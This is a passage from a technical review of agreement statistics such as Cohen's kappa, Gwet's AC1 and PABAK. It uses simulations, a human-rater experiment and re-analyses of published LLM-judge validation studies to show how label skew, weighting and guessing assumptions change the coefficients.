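- Linear weights fit if the harm grows steadily with the distance, as when each point adds the same amount to a student's mark.
- Quadratic weights fit if one-point differences are mostly noise and large errors do the damage. An example is a 1 to 10 quality score on which people rarely agree exactly.

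Linear kappa is also useful when a score might later become a pass mark. Any ordered scale can be cut into "pass" and "fail" between two adjacent scores, and each cut has its own yes/no kappa. Warrens cites proofs that linear kappa is a weighted average of these kappas. In the skewed table, the kappa is 0.53 for a cut between 4 and 5 and 0.66 for a cut between 3 and 4. The weights are the disagreement expected by chance at each cut, 0.343 and 0.058, so the average is 0.55. If the developer already knows the pass mark, the kappa at that cut is more relevant than the average.

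Many rubrics have unequal steps. The difference between "minor error" and "dangerous error" is more serious than the difference between "excellent" and "good", which may be a matter of taste, even if both are one point. Cohen's weighted kappa accepts a separate weight for every cell of the table, so an analyst can give a credit of 0.2 for the first miss and 0.9 for the second. The people who will use the scores are better placed than the analyst to choose these weights, because the choice depends on the consequences of each miss.

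*Constructing Agreement Coefficients* requires researchers to fix custom weights before the study begins, and the same rule makes sense for standard weights. Van Oest warns that researchers may choose lenient weights to make their agreement look better. In the skewed table, an analyst who chose weights after seeing the results could report any of seven values from 0.49 to 0.98. Publishing the full cross-table of scores removes most of the temptation, because readers can then recalculate the coefficient with other weights.

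## Simulations and experiments in which the true reliability is known

When a person and an LLM judge both call a response safe, we can't tell from their ratings whether both knew or one guessed. Ordinary validation data therefore can't show which coefficient is right, because nobody knows how much of the agreement was luck. Researchers get around this by simulating ratings, or by giving people a task with a known answer and counting how often two of them make the same mistake.

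Simulations and experiments both require a definition of true reliability, and definitions differ. Gwet excludes chance agreements from the total number of items, while Aickin includes them. A simulation also needs a rule for how raters guess, and that rule favors any coefficient derived from it.

### Gwet's simulation

Gwet's 2008 paper simulated two raters who label items yes or no, where the correct answer is yes for 95% of items. Each rater tosses a fair coin on a fixed share of the items and is always right on the others. If K is the probability that neither rater guesses on an item, the true reliability is 2K / (1 + K). Gwet drew 500 samples of each of four sizes, from 20 to 100 items. The results for 100 items, converted here from percentage errors to average values, were:

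| | Both guess on 5% of items | One guesses on 20%, the other on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Scott's pi | 0.62 | 0.37 |

AC1 is almost exactly right, and kappa is far too low. But the simulation assumes the same guessing model as AC1 and uses a prevalence that favors AC1. If half of the items were yes, all four coefficients would equal K, which is 0.90 in the first case and 0.76 in the second, so all would be too low. Gwet puts the largest underestimate at about 0.17, when each rater guesses on roughly 35% of items.

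The assumption that guessers toss a coin matters as much as the prevalence. Suppose 95% of items are yes and each rater guesses on 20% of them, so neither rater guesses on 64% of items. In the first column below, guessers toss a coin. In the second, they answer yes 95% of the time, as a judge might if it defaults to the most common answer.

| | Coin toss | Usual mix of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.82 | 0.97 |
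| Items on which neither guesses | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| True reliability by Gwet's definition | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| PABAK | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | 0.64 |

PABAK equals the share of items on which neither rater guesses if the raters guess by coin toss, and kappa equals that share if they guess with the usual mix. AC1 is close to the value given by Gwet's definition in both columns, but only because these raters know most of the answers. If they used the usual mix to guess on half of the items, the true reliability would be 0.78 and AC1 would be 0.92.

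In the simulation by Menzner and Leidner described earlier, the unrelated raters in effect guessed on every item, and PABAK averaged 0.36. The coefficient that uses Scott's chance model averaged near zero, which Menzner and Leidner attribute to the match between that model and the program that generated the ratings. Their simulation therefore favours Scott's model for the same reason that Gwet's favours AC1.

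### Labels cut from a continuous scale

Konstantinidis, Le and Gao (2022), in *An Empirical Comparative Assessment of Inter-Rater Agreement of Binary Outcomes*, simulated raters who never guess. Each rater gives every item a hidden score from a normal distribution, and the correlation between two raters' scores, which is between 0 and 1, is the same for every pair. The rater says yes if the score is above a cutoff. A cutoff at the mean makes half of the labels yes, and a cutoff half a standard deviation higher makes 31% yes. The simulation had two to five raters, 20 to 500 items and 1,000 repetitions of each setting.

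They compared AC1 with Fleiss' kappa, Conger's kappa and Light's kappa, which is the average of Cohen's kappa over all pairs of raters. When half of the labels were yes, all four coefficients had the same expected value. None of them estimates the hidden correlation. For example, at a hidden correlation of 0.5, two raters agree on two thirds of items, so every coefficient is 0.33.

When 31% of the labels were yes, the three kappas still matched each other, but AC1 was higher, especially when the hidden correlation was low. AC1 was about 0.26 for unrelated raters. Konstantinidis and colleagues call this a possible concern but still recommend AC1 because it varied less from sample to sample.

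They also fitted a straight line to the simulated values:

AC1 = 0.256 + 0.744 × Fleiss' kappa

They ask what determines such a line. For yes/no ratings, the divisors given earlier provide the answer. If s is the pooled share of yes, then

1 - AC1 = (1 - Fleiss' kappa) × 2s(1 - s) / (1 - 2s(1 - s))

With s at 0.309, the multiplier is 0.744, which matches the slope in the simulation. With s at 0.05, it is only 0.105, so two judges whose kappas differ by 0.20 would differ by 0.02 on AC1. AC1 has lower variance partly because of this compression, which also shrinks real differences between judges.

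Another exercise by Konstantinidis and colleagues fixed agreement at 80 of 100 items, with 10 disagreements in each direction, and varied how many of the 80 agreements were on yes. Kappa averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.17, while AC1 averaged 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The exercise shows how much each coefficient responds to skew but not which response is correct, because the tables have no true reliability to compare against.

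The same problem affects any comparison that computes the coefficients for every possible cross-table. There are 47,905 ways to divide 64 items among the four cells, but none of these tables comes from raters whose reliability is known, so the analyst has to choose one coefficient as the benchmark. If the benchmark is PABAK, AC1 will do well because it always lies between PABAK and observed agreement, and kappa will do badly because it is 0 whenever the two raters' labels are unrelated, however often they match.

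That property is a reason to class kappa as a measure of association rather than agreement. This is only partly fair, because kappa falls below phi, a pure measure of association, when the raters say yes at different rates.

### How much the coefficients vary between samples

A validation uses a sample of items, and another sample would give a different coefficient. Gwet's 2008 simulation measured how different. When both raters guessed on 5% of items, the standard deviations across samples were:

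| Items | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With 100 items and 95% prevalence, kappa has a standard deviation of 0.158 in this simulation, so an estimate could easily be 0.3 above or below its true value. AC1's standard deviation is 0.026, about a sixth as large, almost entirely because AC1 compresses the scale. Each rater says yes to about 93% of items, and at that rate a difference in kappa becomes a difference 0.155 times as large in AC1. Multiplying 0.158 by 0.155 gives 0.025, close to the simulated 0.026. AC1 would therefore be little better at telling two judges apart.

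Kappa is also unstable in the smallest samples because both raters say yes to everything in about 13% of samples of 20 items, which leaves kappa undefined. Gwet replaced the chance agreement of 1 with 0.99999 in those samples, which sets kappa to 1. Standard formulas for the uncertainty of kappa were accurate for samples of 100, but for samples of 20 they gave a standard error of about 0.18, less than half the actual spread.

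Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, found a more basic mistake in common software. SPSS and the R package rel calculate the standard error of Fleiss' kappa with a formula that Fleiss, Nee and Landis published in 1979. As they said, the formula is valid only for testing whether raters agree beyond chance, but researchers also use it for confidence intervals.

Gwet created a dataset in which seven raters had sorted 3,500 items into five categories, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.561, and drew 100,000 samples of each size from 10 to 50 items. The old formula's 95% confidence intervals contained 0.561 in 60% of samples with 10 items and 56% with 50. Intervals from Gwet's replacement formula contained it in 93% and 95%. With 50 items, the old formula's standard error was 0.016, while kappa's actual standard deviation across samples was 0.041. The true value here is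 Fleiss' kappa for all 3,500 items, so the simulation tests the intervals, not whether kappa is the right measure.

Small samples also make it hard to detect differences in agreement. Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, generated yes/no ratings with a chosen AC1 for two separate groups of items and tested whether the groups differed. With 20 items per group and evenly split labels, the test detected the difference in 17% of 10,000 runs when the true AC1 values were 0.3 and 0.6, and in 37% when they were 0.5 and 0.9. A developer who compares a judge's AC1 on two topics with 20 responses each will usually miss differences this large. Comparing two judges on the same responses needs a different test, because their results are not independent.

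### An experiment with real raters

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, used people instead of simulated raters. More than 300 raters from 53 cities judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had drawn the bars, so they knew every correct answer. They chose the lengths so that an unsure rater would hesitate only between the longest and second-longest bars.

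When two raters agree on the wrong bar, they must have done so by chance. Two people guessing between two bars are as likely to agree on the right one as on the wrong one, so the researchers estimated chance agreement as twice the share of wrong agreements. They defined true reliability as observed agreement minus chance agreement. On average, raters agreed on 68.5% of items, of which 13.0 percentage points were chance agreement, leaving a true reliability of 0.555.

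The researchers varied three things:

- The number of categories was two, four, six or eight. The extra categories were much shorter bars, which raters chose in only 2.9% of decisions.
- The two longest bars differed by one to eight pixels, which gave eight levels of difficulty.
- The split between the two main answers was 50:50, 75:25 or 99:1.

They formed 9,950 pairs of ratings and sampled from these to build 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each, with four sessions for each combination of conditions. For each session they computed percent agreement and six chance-corrected indices. Bennett's S sets chance agreement to 1/q, and Perreault and Leigh's index is the square root of S, or 0 if S is negative.

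| Index | Average value (truth: 0.555) | Average absolute error | Variance in true reliability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.685 | 0.130 | 84% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.600 | 0.093 | 72% |
| Bennett's S | 0.556 | 0.096 | 69% |
| Perreault and Leigh's index | 0.726 | 0.180 | 60% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.241 | 0.323 | 31% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.240 | 0.324 | 31% |
| Scott's pi | 0.237 | 0.327 | 31% |

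Percent agreement was the best predictor of which sessions were reliable, and AC1 was closest to true reliability. Kappa, pi and alpha did worst on both, mainly because of skew. Moving from a 50:50 split to a 99:1 split left true reliability almost unchanged, at 0.55 and 0.56, but kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while AC1 went from 0.59 to 0.62.

The chance corrections also adjusted poorly to task difficulty. Real chance agreement rose from 0.02 for the easiest bars to 0.38 for the hardest, while kappa's estimate fell from 0.63 to 0.51 and AC1's rose only from 0.15 to 0.19. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a better index would estimate chance agreement from how difficult the task is.

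AC1's average error is small partly because larger errors in opposite directions cancel out. With two categories, AC1 averaged 0.47 and true reliability was 0.54. With eight categories, AC1 was 0.66 and true reliability was 0.58, because extra categories raise AC1 even if raters hardly use them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this cancellation explains much of AC1's success.

### Why percent agreement predicted so well

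The experiment's definition of truth gives percent agreement an advantage. Suppose each rater errs with probability e on any item, independently of the other. They are both right on (1 - e)² of items and both wrong on e². True reliability in the experiment is the first share minus the second, which is 1 - 2e. Observed agreement, p_a, is their sum, and it follows that

true reliability = √(2p_a - 1)

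Under this model, true reliability depends on observed agreement and nothing else. The data fit well except for the hardest bars:

| Difference between the two longest bars | Observed agreement | √(2p_a - 1) | Measured true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.844 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 4 pixels | 0.659 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 1 pixel | 0.523 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

A coefficient that also uses the skew or the number of categories is bound to predict this target less well, because neither is relevant to it. For two categories, the formula is the same as Perreault and Leigh's index. That index averaged 0.58 in the two-category sessions, closer to the true 0.54 than any of the others, but it ranked fourth overall because it rises as categories are added.

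The experiment also defines true reliability differently from Gwet's simulation. If two raters each toss a coin on 20% of items, each has an error rate of 10%. Their true reliability is 0.80 in the experiment and would be 0.78 in Gwet's simulation. The experiment's value is higher than 0.64, the share of items on which neither rater guesses, because it also counts an agreement as real when one rater knows the answer and the other guesses it correctly.

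Zhao and colleagues also write that an index using the usual correction formula with the right chance agreement would inevitably underestimate reliability, but it would overestimate it. With their averages, the formula gives (0.685 - 0.130) / (1 - 0.130) = 0.64, which is above 0.555 because the formula divides 0.555 by a number smaller than 1. Their own threshold for over- and underestimates also implies an overestimate.

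The raters didn't know how common each answer was, and the researchers built the skewed sessions afterwards, so skew could not have changed how people guessed. At a 99:1 split, a true reliability of 0.56 implies an error rate of about 22%. If errors were equally common for both answers, only about 3% of the ratings in the rare category would be correct. Kappa's value of 0.04 is therefore a poor estimate of how well the raters judged the bars, though it is a useful warning for anyone who plans to act on the rare label.

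The 384 sessions are also not fully independent, because their 38,400 pairs were drawn from 9,950 distinct pairs, so each appears about four times on average. This reuse matters little for the large gaps between kappa and AC1, but the gap between AC1 and S may not be meaningful.

### What carries over to LLM judges

The experiment is good evidence that kappa, pi and alpha scores are not comparable measures of rater skill when the mix of labels differs. This probably holds for LLM judges too, because it follows from the algebra. The experiment's ranking of the indices is less likely to carry over, because it depends on raters guessing evenly between two answers and making independent mistakes.

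LLM judges may do neither, since a judge that can't determine the right label may default to the usual one. Zhao and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that developers can program expectations about prevalence into a machine rater. They propose experiments, not yet run, in which raters know what to expect. The earlier calculation with the usual mix of labels shows that kappa can be exactly right under a different rule for guessing.

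The five GPT-4o runs that Yamauchi and colleagues compared also agreed closely with each other, so most of a judge's mistakes tend to repeat rather than occur at random. Two judges trained on similar data could make the same mistake for the same reason. If they gave the same wrong answer on 10% of items, the experiment's method would subtract 20 points for chance agreement, even though those matching errors were not due to chance.

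The experiment also cannot distinguish kappa from alpha, which differ mainly when one rater is more lenient than the other. The two were almost equal throughout, apparently because each session combined pairs from many different people, so neither side of the pair was consistently more lenient.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that researchers could subtract about 15 points from percent agreement to get a crude estimate of reliability. For LLM judges, this would be misleading when one label is rare. A judge that calls every response safe would get a reliability of about 0.75 if the human rater called 90% of the responses safe.

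Researchers could run a similar experiment with LLM judges. They could plant known errors in some responses, or use answers that a program can check, and have a person and a judge grade all of them at several prevalences of incorrect responses. The share of items on which both are wrong would show whether their mistakes are independent. The experiment would measure the judge's error rate on each label directly, so it would mainly be useful for choosing a coefficient for tasks without a known answer.

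### Ordered scores

These simulations and experiments test AC1 and unweighted kappa, and none uses weights, so AC1's good results don't show that AC2 works on a 1 to 5 scale.

A calculation can extend the guessing example to ordered scores. Suppose that the correct scores are 5 for 78% of responses, 4 for 19% and 3 for 3%, as in the earlier skewed table. A person and a judge each guess on 20% of responses and are right on the others. Their guesses are either spread evenly over the five scores or follow the usual mix of 3s, 4s and 5s. With quadratic weights, the expected values are:

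| | Guesses spread evenly | Usual mix of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Responses on which neither guesses | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| True reliability by Gwet's definition | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Quadratic AC2 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.15 | 0.64 |

AC2 is too low in the first column, even though the raters guess in the way it assumes. Its formula uses the spread of the scores to estimate how often at least one rater guessed, and it gives 64% of responses when the true figure is 36%, because part of the spread comes from real differences between the responses. Quadratic kappa is very low because the random 1s and 2s account for most of the variation in the scores.

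The second column is probably closer to how an unsure judge behaves. In that case, kappa equals the share of responses on which neither rater guesses, and AC2 matches Gwet's definition. But AC2 would still be 0.95 for these scores if both raters guessed on every response, as shown earlier.

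## Studies of yes/no ratings in which one label dominates

When one label dominates, many researchers choose AC1 over kappa and cite a few medical papers that calculated both coefficients for the same ratings.

### The re-analyses that made AC1 popular

In *A Comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, pairs of interviewers judged whether each of 67 patients had various personality disorders. Kappa ranged from 0 to 1 across the diagnoses, while AC1 was never below 0.75. On Landis and Koch's scale, one pair's agreement would be "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757).

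If both raters made the diagnosis equally often, solving the earlier formulas for kappa and AC1 together shows that they agreed on about 84% of patients and gave the diagnosis to about 23%. The coefficients contain no further information about the raters' skill, so the choice between "moderate" and "substantial" depends on how good 84% agreement is at that prevalence.

Zec and colleagues also compared kappa with AC1 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017). Three evaluators classified 57 randomized trials by design, unit of randomization and type of primary endpoint. Kappa was so low that agreement looked unsatisfactory, while AC1 was in line with observed agreement. Zec and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use AC1.

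Both papers treat AC1's closeness to observed agreement as an advantage. But chance correction is supposed to improve on observed agreement, and by this test the best coefficient would be one with no correction at all. Neither paper had an independent measure of how reliable the raters were, so they show that the coefficients differ but not which one is right. Even so, three of the recent LLM studies described below cite the personality disorder paper as support for AC1.

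### Screening papers for systematic reviews

Researchers writing a systematic review first read the titles and abstracts of all the papers their search found and exclude most of them. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, had nine LLMs repeat this step for 34,528 papers from 24 published reviews. The original reviewers had included 4,197 of the papers, or 12%.

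Huotala and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa would fall close to zero in reviews where nearly all the decisions are the same. They found an average AC1 of 0.864 over the 36 pairs of LLMs and conclude that the LLMs mostly make the same decisions. This figure compares LLMs with each other, not with the reviewers. Huotala and colleagues point out that models with much the same training data may agree by making the same mistakes.

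The reported comparisons of the LLMs with the reviewers use precision, recall and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Kappa and AC1 can be calculated from these figures. The table shows both for two of the LLMs and for a hypothetical judge that excludes every paper.

| | Excludes every paper | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
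| Gwet's AC1 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Recall on included papers | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Precision | undefined | 0.60 | 0.40 |

GPT-4.1 mini's AC1 is barely higher than that of an imaginary judge that excludes every paper, and GPT-4o's is clearly lower, although GPT-4o finds more of the relevant papers than any of the other LLMs. Kappa ranks the imaginary judge last but is also higher for GPT-4.1 mini than for GPT-4o. Switching from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4o would recover about 930 relevant papers and let through about 2,900 more irrelevant ones. Huotala and colleagues note that missing a relevant paper harms a review more than letting through an irrelevant one, which reviewers usually catch when they read the full text. GPT-4o could well be the better screener, but a reader could not tell this from either coefficient.

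The AC1 between GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o is 0.826. GPT-4.1 mini includes about 9% of papers and GPT-4o about 20%, so AC1 would be about 0.67 even if their decisions were unrelated. The published values imply that the two models agree on about 87% of papers and have a kappa of about 0.48. In about nine in ten of their disagreements, only GPT-4o included the paper. The models differ mainly in how strict they are, which matters a lot to a reviewer choosing between them.

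Huotala and colleagues also rewrote the inclusion and exclusion criteria of seven reviews on which the LLMs had done badly, assuming that more agreement between LLMs would bring more accuracy. They then had eight newer LLMs screen a sample of 448 papers from these reviews. Average AC1 between the LLMs on the individual criteria rose from 0.847 to 0.866, but the LLMs still missed 83% of the relevant papers on average, compared with 88% under the old criteria.

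One of the rewritten criteria shows how a rare label can distort AC1. The original version excluded articles that described prototypes without discussing method, were not in English, were not peer reviewed or were already in the review, and it had an AC1 of 0.475. Huotala and colleagues made "Written in English" a separate criterion, which had an AC1 of 1.000, and they call this clear evidence that splitting helps. But AC1 for the part about method was 0.416, slightly lower than for the original criterion. If nearly all the papers were in English, as seems likely, an AC1 of 1.000 shows only that every LLM gave the obvious answer, not that any of them could spot a paper in another language.

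### Relevance judgments in one-sided clusters

Researchers test search engines on collections of queries and passages in which people have judged whether each passage is relevant. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) compares four LLM judges with the human labels in two collections from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The 2019 collection has 9,260 judgments, 27% of them "relevant", and the 2020 collection has 11,386, 15% of them "relevant".

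Mohtadi and Demartini grouped query-passage pairs with similar meanings into clusters and measured agreement within each cluster. Many clusters contained almost entirely relevant or almost entirely irrelevant passages. For GPT-4o on the 2019 collection, kappa fell toward zero in these one-sided clusters, but AC1 did not. Mohtadi and Demartini plotted both coefficients for each cluster and concluded that kappa is too unstable to use.

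The plot doesn't show whether the low kappas were wrong. In a cluster where most passages are irrelevant, kappa is near zero if the judge misses the few relevant ones, or if it finds one or two of them but labels many irrelevant passages relevant. Mohtadi and Demartini don't report observed agreement or recall for the clusters. A judge that called every passage irrelevant would have an AC1 of 0.65 on the whole 2019 collection and 0.83 on the 2020 one.

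Prevalence also affects the study's main measure, the gap between a query's highest and lowest AC1 across clusters. A gap of 0.5 or more counts as a sign of bias. A judge that calls every passage irrelevant has an AC1 of about 0.95 in a cluster where 5% of the passages are relevant and 0.20 in a cluster where half are. The gap of 0.75 would suggest that the judge is unreliable on one kind of passage, even though its labels are equally uninformative in both clusters.

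AC1 can be high and stable in part of a collection just because that part contains few relevant passages, and a judge could miss all of them without lowering AC1 much. This weakens the recommendation to use LLM judges where agreement is strong and stable and to save human effort for the other passages.

The best evidence on the rare label comes from a reading of the ten most unstable queries in each collection. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 consistently tended to miss relevant passages. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, for example, people had marked passages about coverage of CPAP and BiPAP, two kinds of breathing machine, as relevant, but the judges rejected them. Recall for each cluster would show how common such misses were among the thousands of judgments that nobody read.

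### Rare tactics in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private messages. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) wanted an LLM to mark which of eight tactics each message contained, such as reasoning, an apology or a compliment. Three of the authors labeled 128 messages as a reference and agreed with one another at an average AC1 of 0.678. Three small open models then labeled the same messages with four kinds of prompt. Qwen3-8B agreed best with the reference labels when its prompt included both instructions and examples.

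Li and colleagues say they prefer AC1 to Fleiss' kappa because most of the tactics are absent from most messages. As evidence that the annotators agree even when a tactic is rare, they cite cross-tables of the human labels in which most items lie on the diagonal. But when nearly every answer is no, the no-no cell alone can hold almost all the items. Whether the annotators agree on the rare tactics depends on how the yes-yes cell compares with the two disagreement cells.

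Li and colleagues also write that an AC1 of 0 means chance-level agreement. This is far from true for rare tactics, where unrelated ratings can have a high AC1.

The judges' AC1 was high for apologies and compliments, which Li and colleagues describe as socially straightforward tactics. They also list both among the tactics with very few yes labels. If six of the 128 messages contained an apology, a judge that never marked one would have an AC1 of 0.95, well above Li and colleagues' 0.80 threshold for "substantial" agreement. The ease of the task may still explain part of the high AC1, since the judges did worse on expressions of personal thoughts, which were also rare. Recall on the messages that the experts marked as apologies would separate the two explanations, though the estimate would be rough with so few messages.

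Li and colleagues then used Qwen3-8B to label the messages in 4,000 games and related the tactics to success. In a regression that also included message length and the other tactics, apologies and compliments had almost no association with gaining territory. These tactics may matter little in the game, but a judge that missed most apologies would also tend to produce a weak association.

### A debiasing study that omits kappa

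LLM judges often prefer an answer that displays citations, even when the citations add nothing. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested prompts that tell the judge to ignore such features. They found that strict prompts removed the bias but also led judges to declare ties between answers of different quality. Two annotators labeled several sets of pairs to establish which answers differed. For these labels, Zhao, Wang and Chen report raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 but not kappa, because kappa drops sharply when labels are skewed.

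One set had 200 pairs expected to be equivalent. The annotators agreed on 184 pairs (92%), and both called 183 of them equivalent. PABAK was 0.840 and AC1 was 0.918. The PABAK is 2 × 0.92 - 1, the formula for two labels, but the annotators chose from four. The corresponding coefficient for four labels, Brennan and Prediger's, would be 0.893. The AC1 seems to use all four labels, so the two published coefficients were probably calculated with different numbers of labels.

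Kappa would have been between about 0.07 and 0.10, depending on how many of the less common labels each annotator gave. This low value reflects real disagreement about the exceptions, since the annotators agreed on only one of the 17 pairs that at least one of them labelled not equivalent. But Zhao, Wang and Chen needed to know only that nearly all the pairs were equivalent. Both annotators labelled 183 of the 200 pairs equivalent, and this raw count is more useful here than any of the three coefficients because it shows directly what they needed to know.

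The main claim rests on another set of 100 pairs, in which the answer with citations had weaker reasoning. Both annotators preferred the better-reasoned answer in the same 91 pairs and called the other nine a tie. Kappa is always 1 when raters agree completely and use more than one label, so it would have been 1 here. The reason given for omitting kappa therefore doesn't apply to this set, even though its labels are skewed.

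The same 100 pairs show how two judges used the rare label. With a prompt that told them to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned a tie to 42 pairs and DeepSeek V4-Flash to 33. Only 12% of Claude's ties and 15% of DeepSeek's matched a tie from the annotators, which means that each judge found five of the nine real ties. If every pair is classed as a tie or not a tie, the coefficients are:

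| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs called a tie | 42 | 33 |
| Real ties found, out of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Precision on ties | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Observed agreement | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

These judges use the rare label too often, whereas the earlier studies raised the concern that judges might miss it. Recall alone would not reveal this problem, since both judges found just over half of the real ties. A judge that declared ties at random in 42% of pairs would find almost four of the nine, so Claude's five are only slightly better than chance.

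### Imbalance as an argument for kappa

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) also expected imbalanced labels and chose kappa for that reason. They tested whether LLMs could judge how safely chatbots respond to users with psychosis, who may have delusions or hallucinations. They made 16 messages in the voice of such users, based on clinical case descriptions, and collected one response to each message from each of four chatbots.

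Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write seven yes/no criteria, such as whether the response validates the user's delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two people each applied all seven criteria to the 64 responses, making 448 decisions apiece, and their kappa was 0.80. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and the resulting labels served as the reference for three LLM judges.

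| Compared with the human consensus | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Qwen | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.74 |

For individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Researchers in the other studies could have cited the same imbalance as a reason to avoid kappa, and neither choice rests on an algebraic mistake. On skewed data, kappa is better than percentage agreement but seems too harsh compared with AC1. However, AC1 approaches percentage agreement as one label becomes rarer, so anyone who thinks skew makes percentages misleading has the same reason to distrust a high AC1.

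The choice of coefficient therefore depends on how much the rare cases matter, and imbalance alone can't justify either choice. In a safety evaluation the rare cases are often the dangerous ones, so Reese and colleagues had good reason to prefer a coefficient that is 0 for a judge that always gives the same answer.

Kappa's instability when a label is rare is a bigger problem for individual criteria, because each has only 64 responses. If three responses violate a criterion, a judge that raises no false alarms has a kappa of 0.79 if it finds two of them and 0.49 if it finds one.

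For this reason, the range from 0.34 to 1.00 may partly reflect how few violations some criteria had. A kappa of 0.34 could also come from a judge that misses responses that validate delusions or from one that flags harmless responses. The four counts in each criterion's cross-table would show which, and a clinician would treat the two kinds of error very differently.

### Recall on the rare label

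Recall is a useful companion figure partly because it doesn't depend directly on how common the rare label is. Huotala and colleagues provide a real example, because they also tested the LLMs on a 5% sample of their papers that gave small reviews more weight. Reviewers had included 21% of the papers in the sample, compared with 12% of the full set. These are the results for the same two LLMs, with kappa and AC1 again calculated from the published precision and recall:

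| | GPT-4.1 mini, full set | GPT-4.1 mini, sample | GPT-4o, full set | GPT-4o, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Recall falls by only 0.02 for each LLM. AC1 falls by 0.09 for both, and their ranking by kappa reverses. Precision rises, mainly because relevant papers make up more of the sample. Precision measured on a test set with extra rare cases is therefore higher than it would be in everyday use, unless the analyst reweights the results to the usual prevalence.

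Recall can still change if the rare cases change. The share of relevant papers found, averaged over LLMs, ranged from 15% to 82% across the 24 reviews. In two of the reviews, the data contained only papers that the reviewers had included, so kappa between an LLM and the reviewers would be 0 however many papers the LLM found. The LLMs found 26% of the relevant papers in one and 79% in the other.

When two human raters are compared and neither is the reference, recall has no obvious definition. The analyst can instead report positive agreement, which is the share of both raters' yes labels that the other rater matched. In the earlier set of 100 responses where the raters agreed on 90, each rater said yes to six, but both said yes to only one, so positive agreement is 2 out of 12, or 0.17. Li and colleagues could have reported this figure for each tactic from the cross-tables they plotted.

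The precision of a recall estimate depends on the number of rare cases, not on the total number of items. Huotala and colleagues had 4,197 included papers, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1 mini's recall is narrow, from 0.42 to 0.45. For a judge that found five of nine ties, the interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.81. A random sample would need about 2,000 items to contain 100 cases of a label with 5% prevalence, and the recall estimate would still be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

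Researchers can save effort by sampling more heavily from items that are likely to have the rare label, but they should not rely only on the judge's verdicts to find those items. If people check only the items a judge flags, they can estimate its precision but not its recall, because the cases it missed are all among the items it did not flag.

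## Studies of LLM judges on graded scales

On a graded scale the analyst chooses both a chance model and weights, and published validations often change both at once. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Bloomberg, shows the effect because it reports seven statistics for the same ratings. It examined which LLMs could stand in for human raters on Bloomberg Law, a legal research service that finds documents and writes answers from them. People and six LLM judges scored passages from 1 to 4 for relevance to 117 real user queries.

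### Six judges and seven statistics

| | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Linear AC2 | Quadratic AC2 | Alpha | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
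| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

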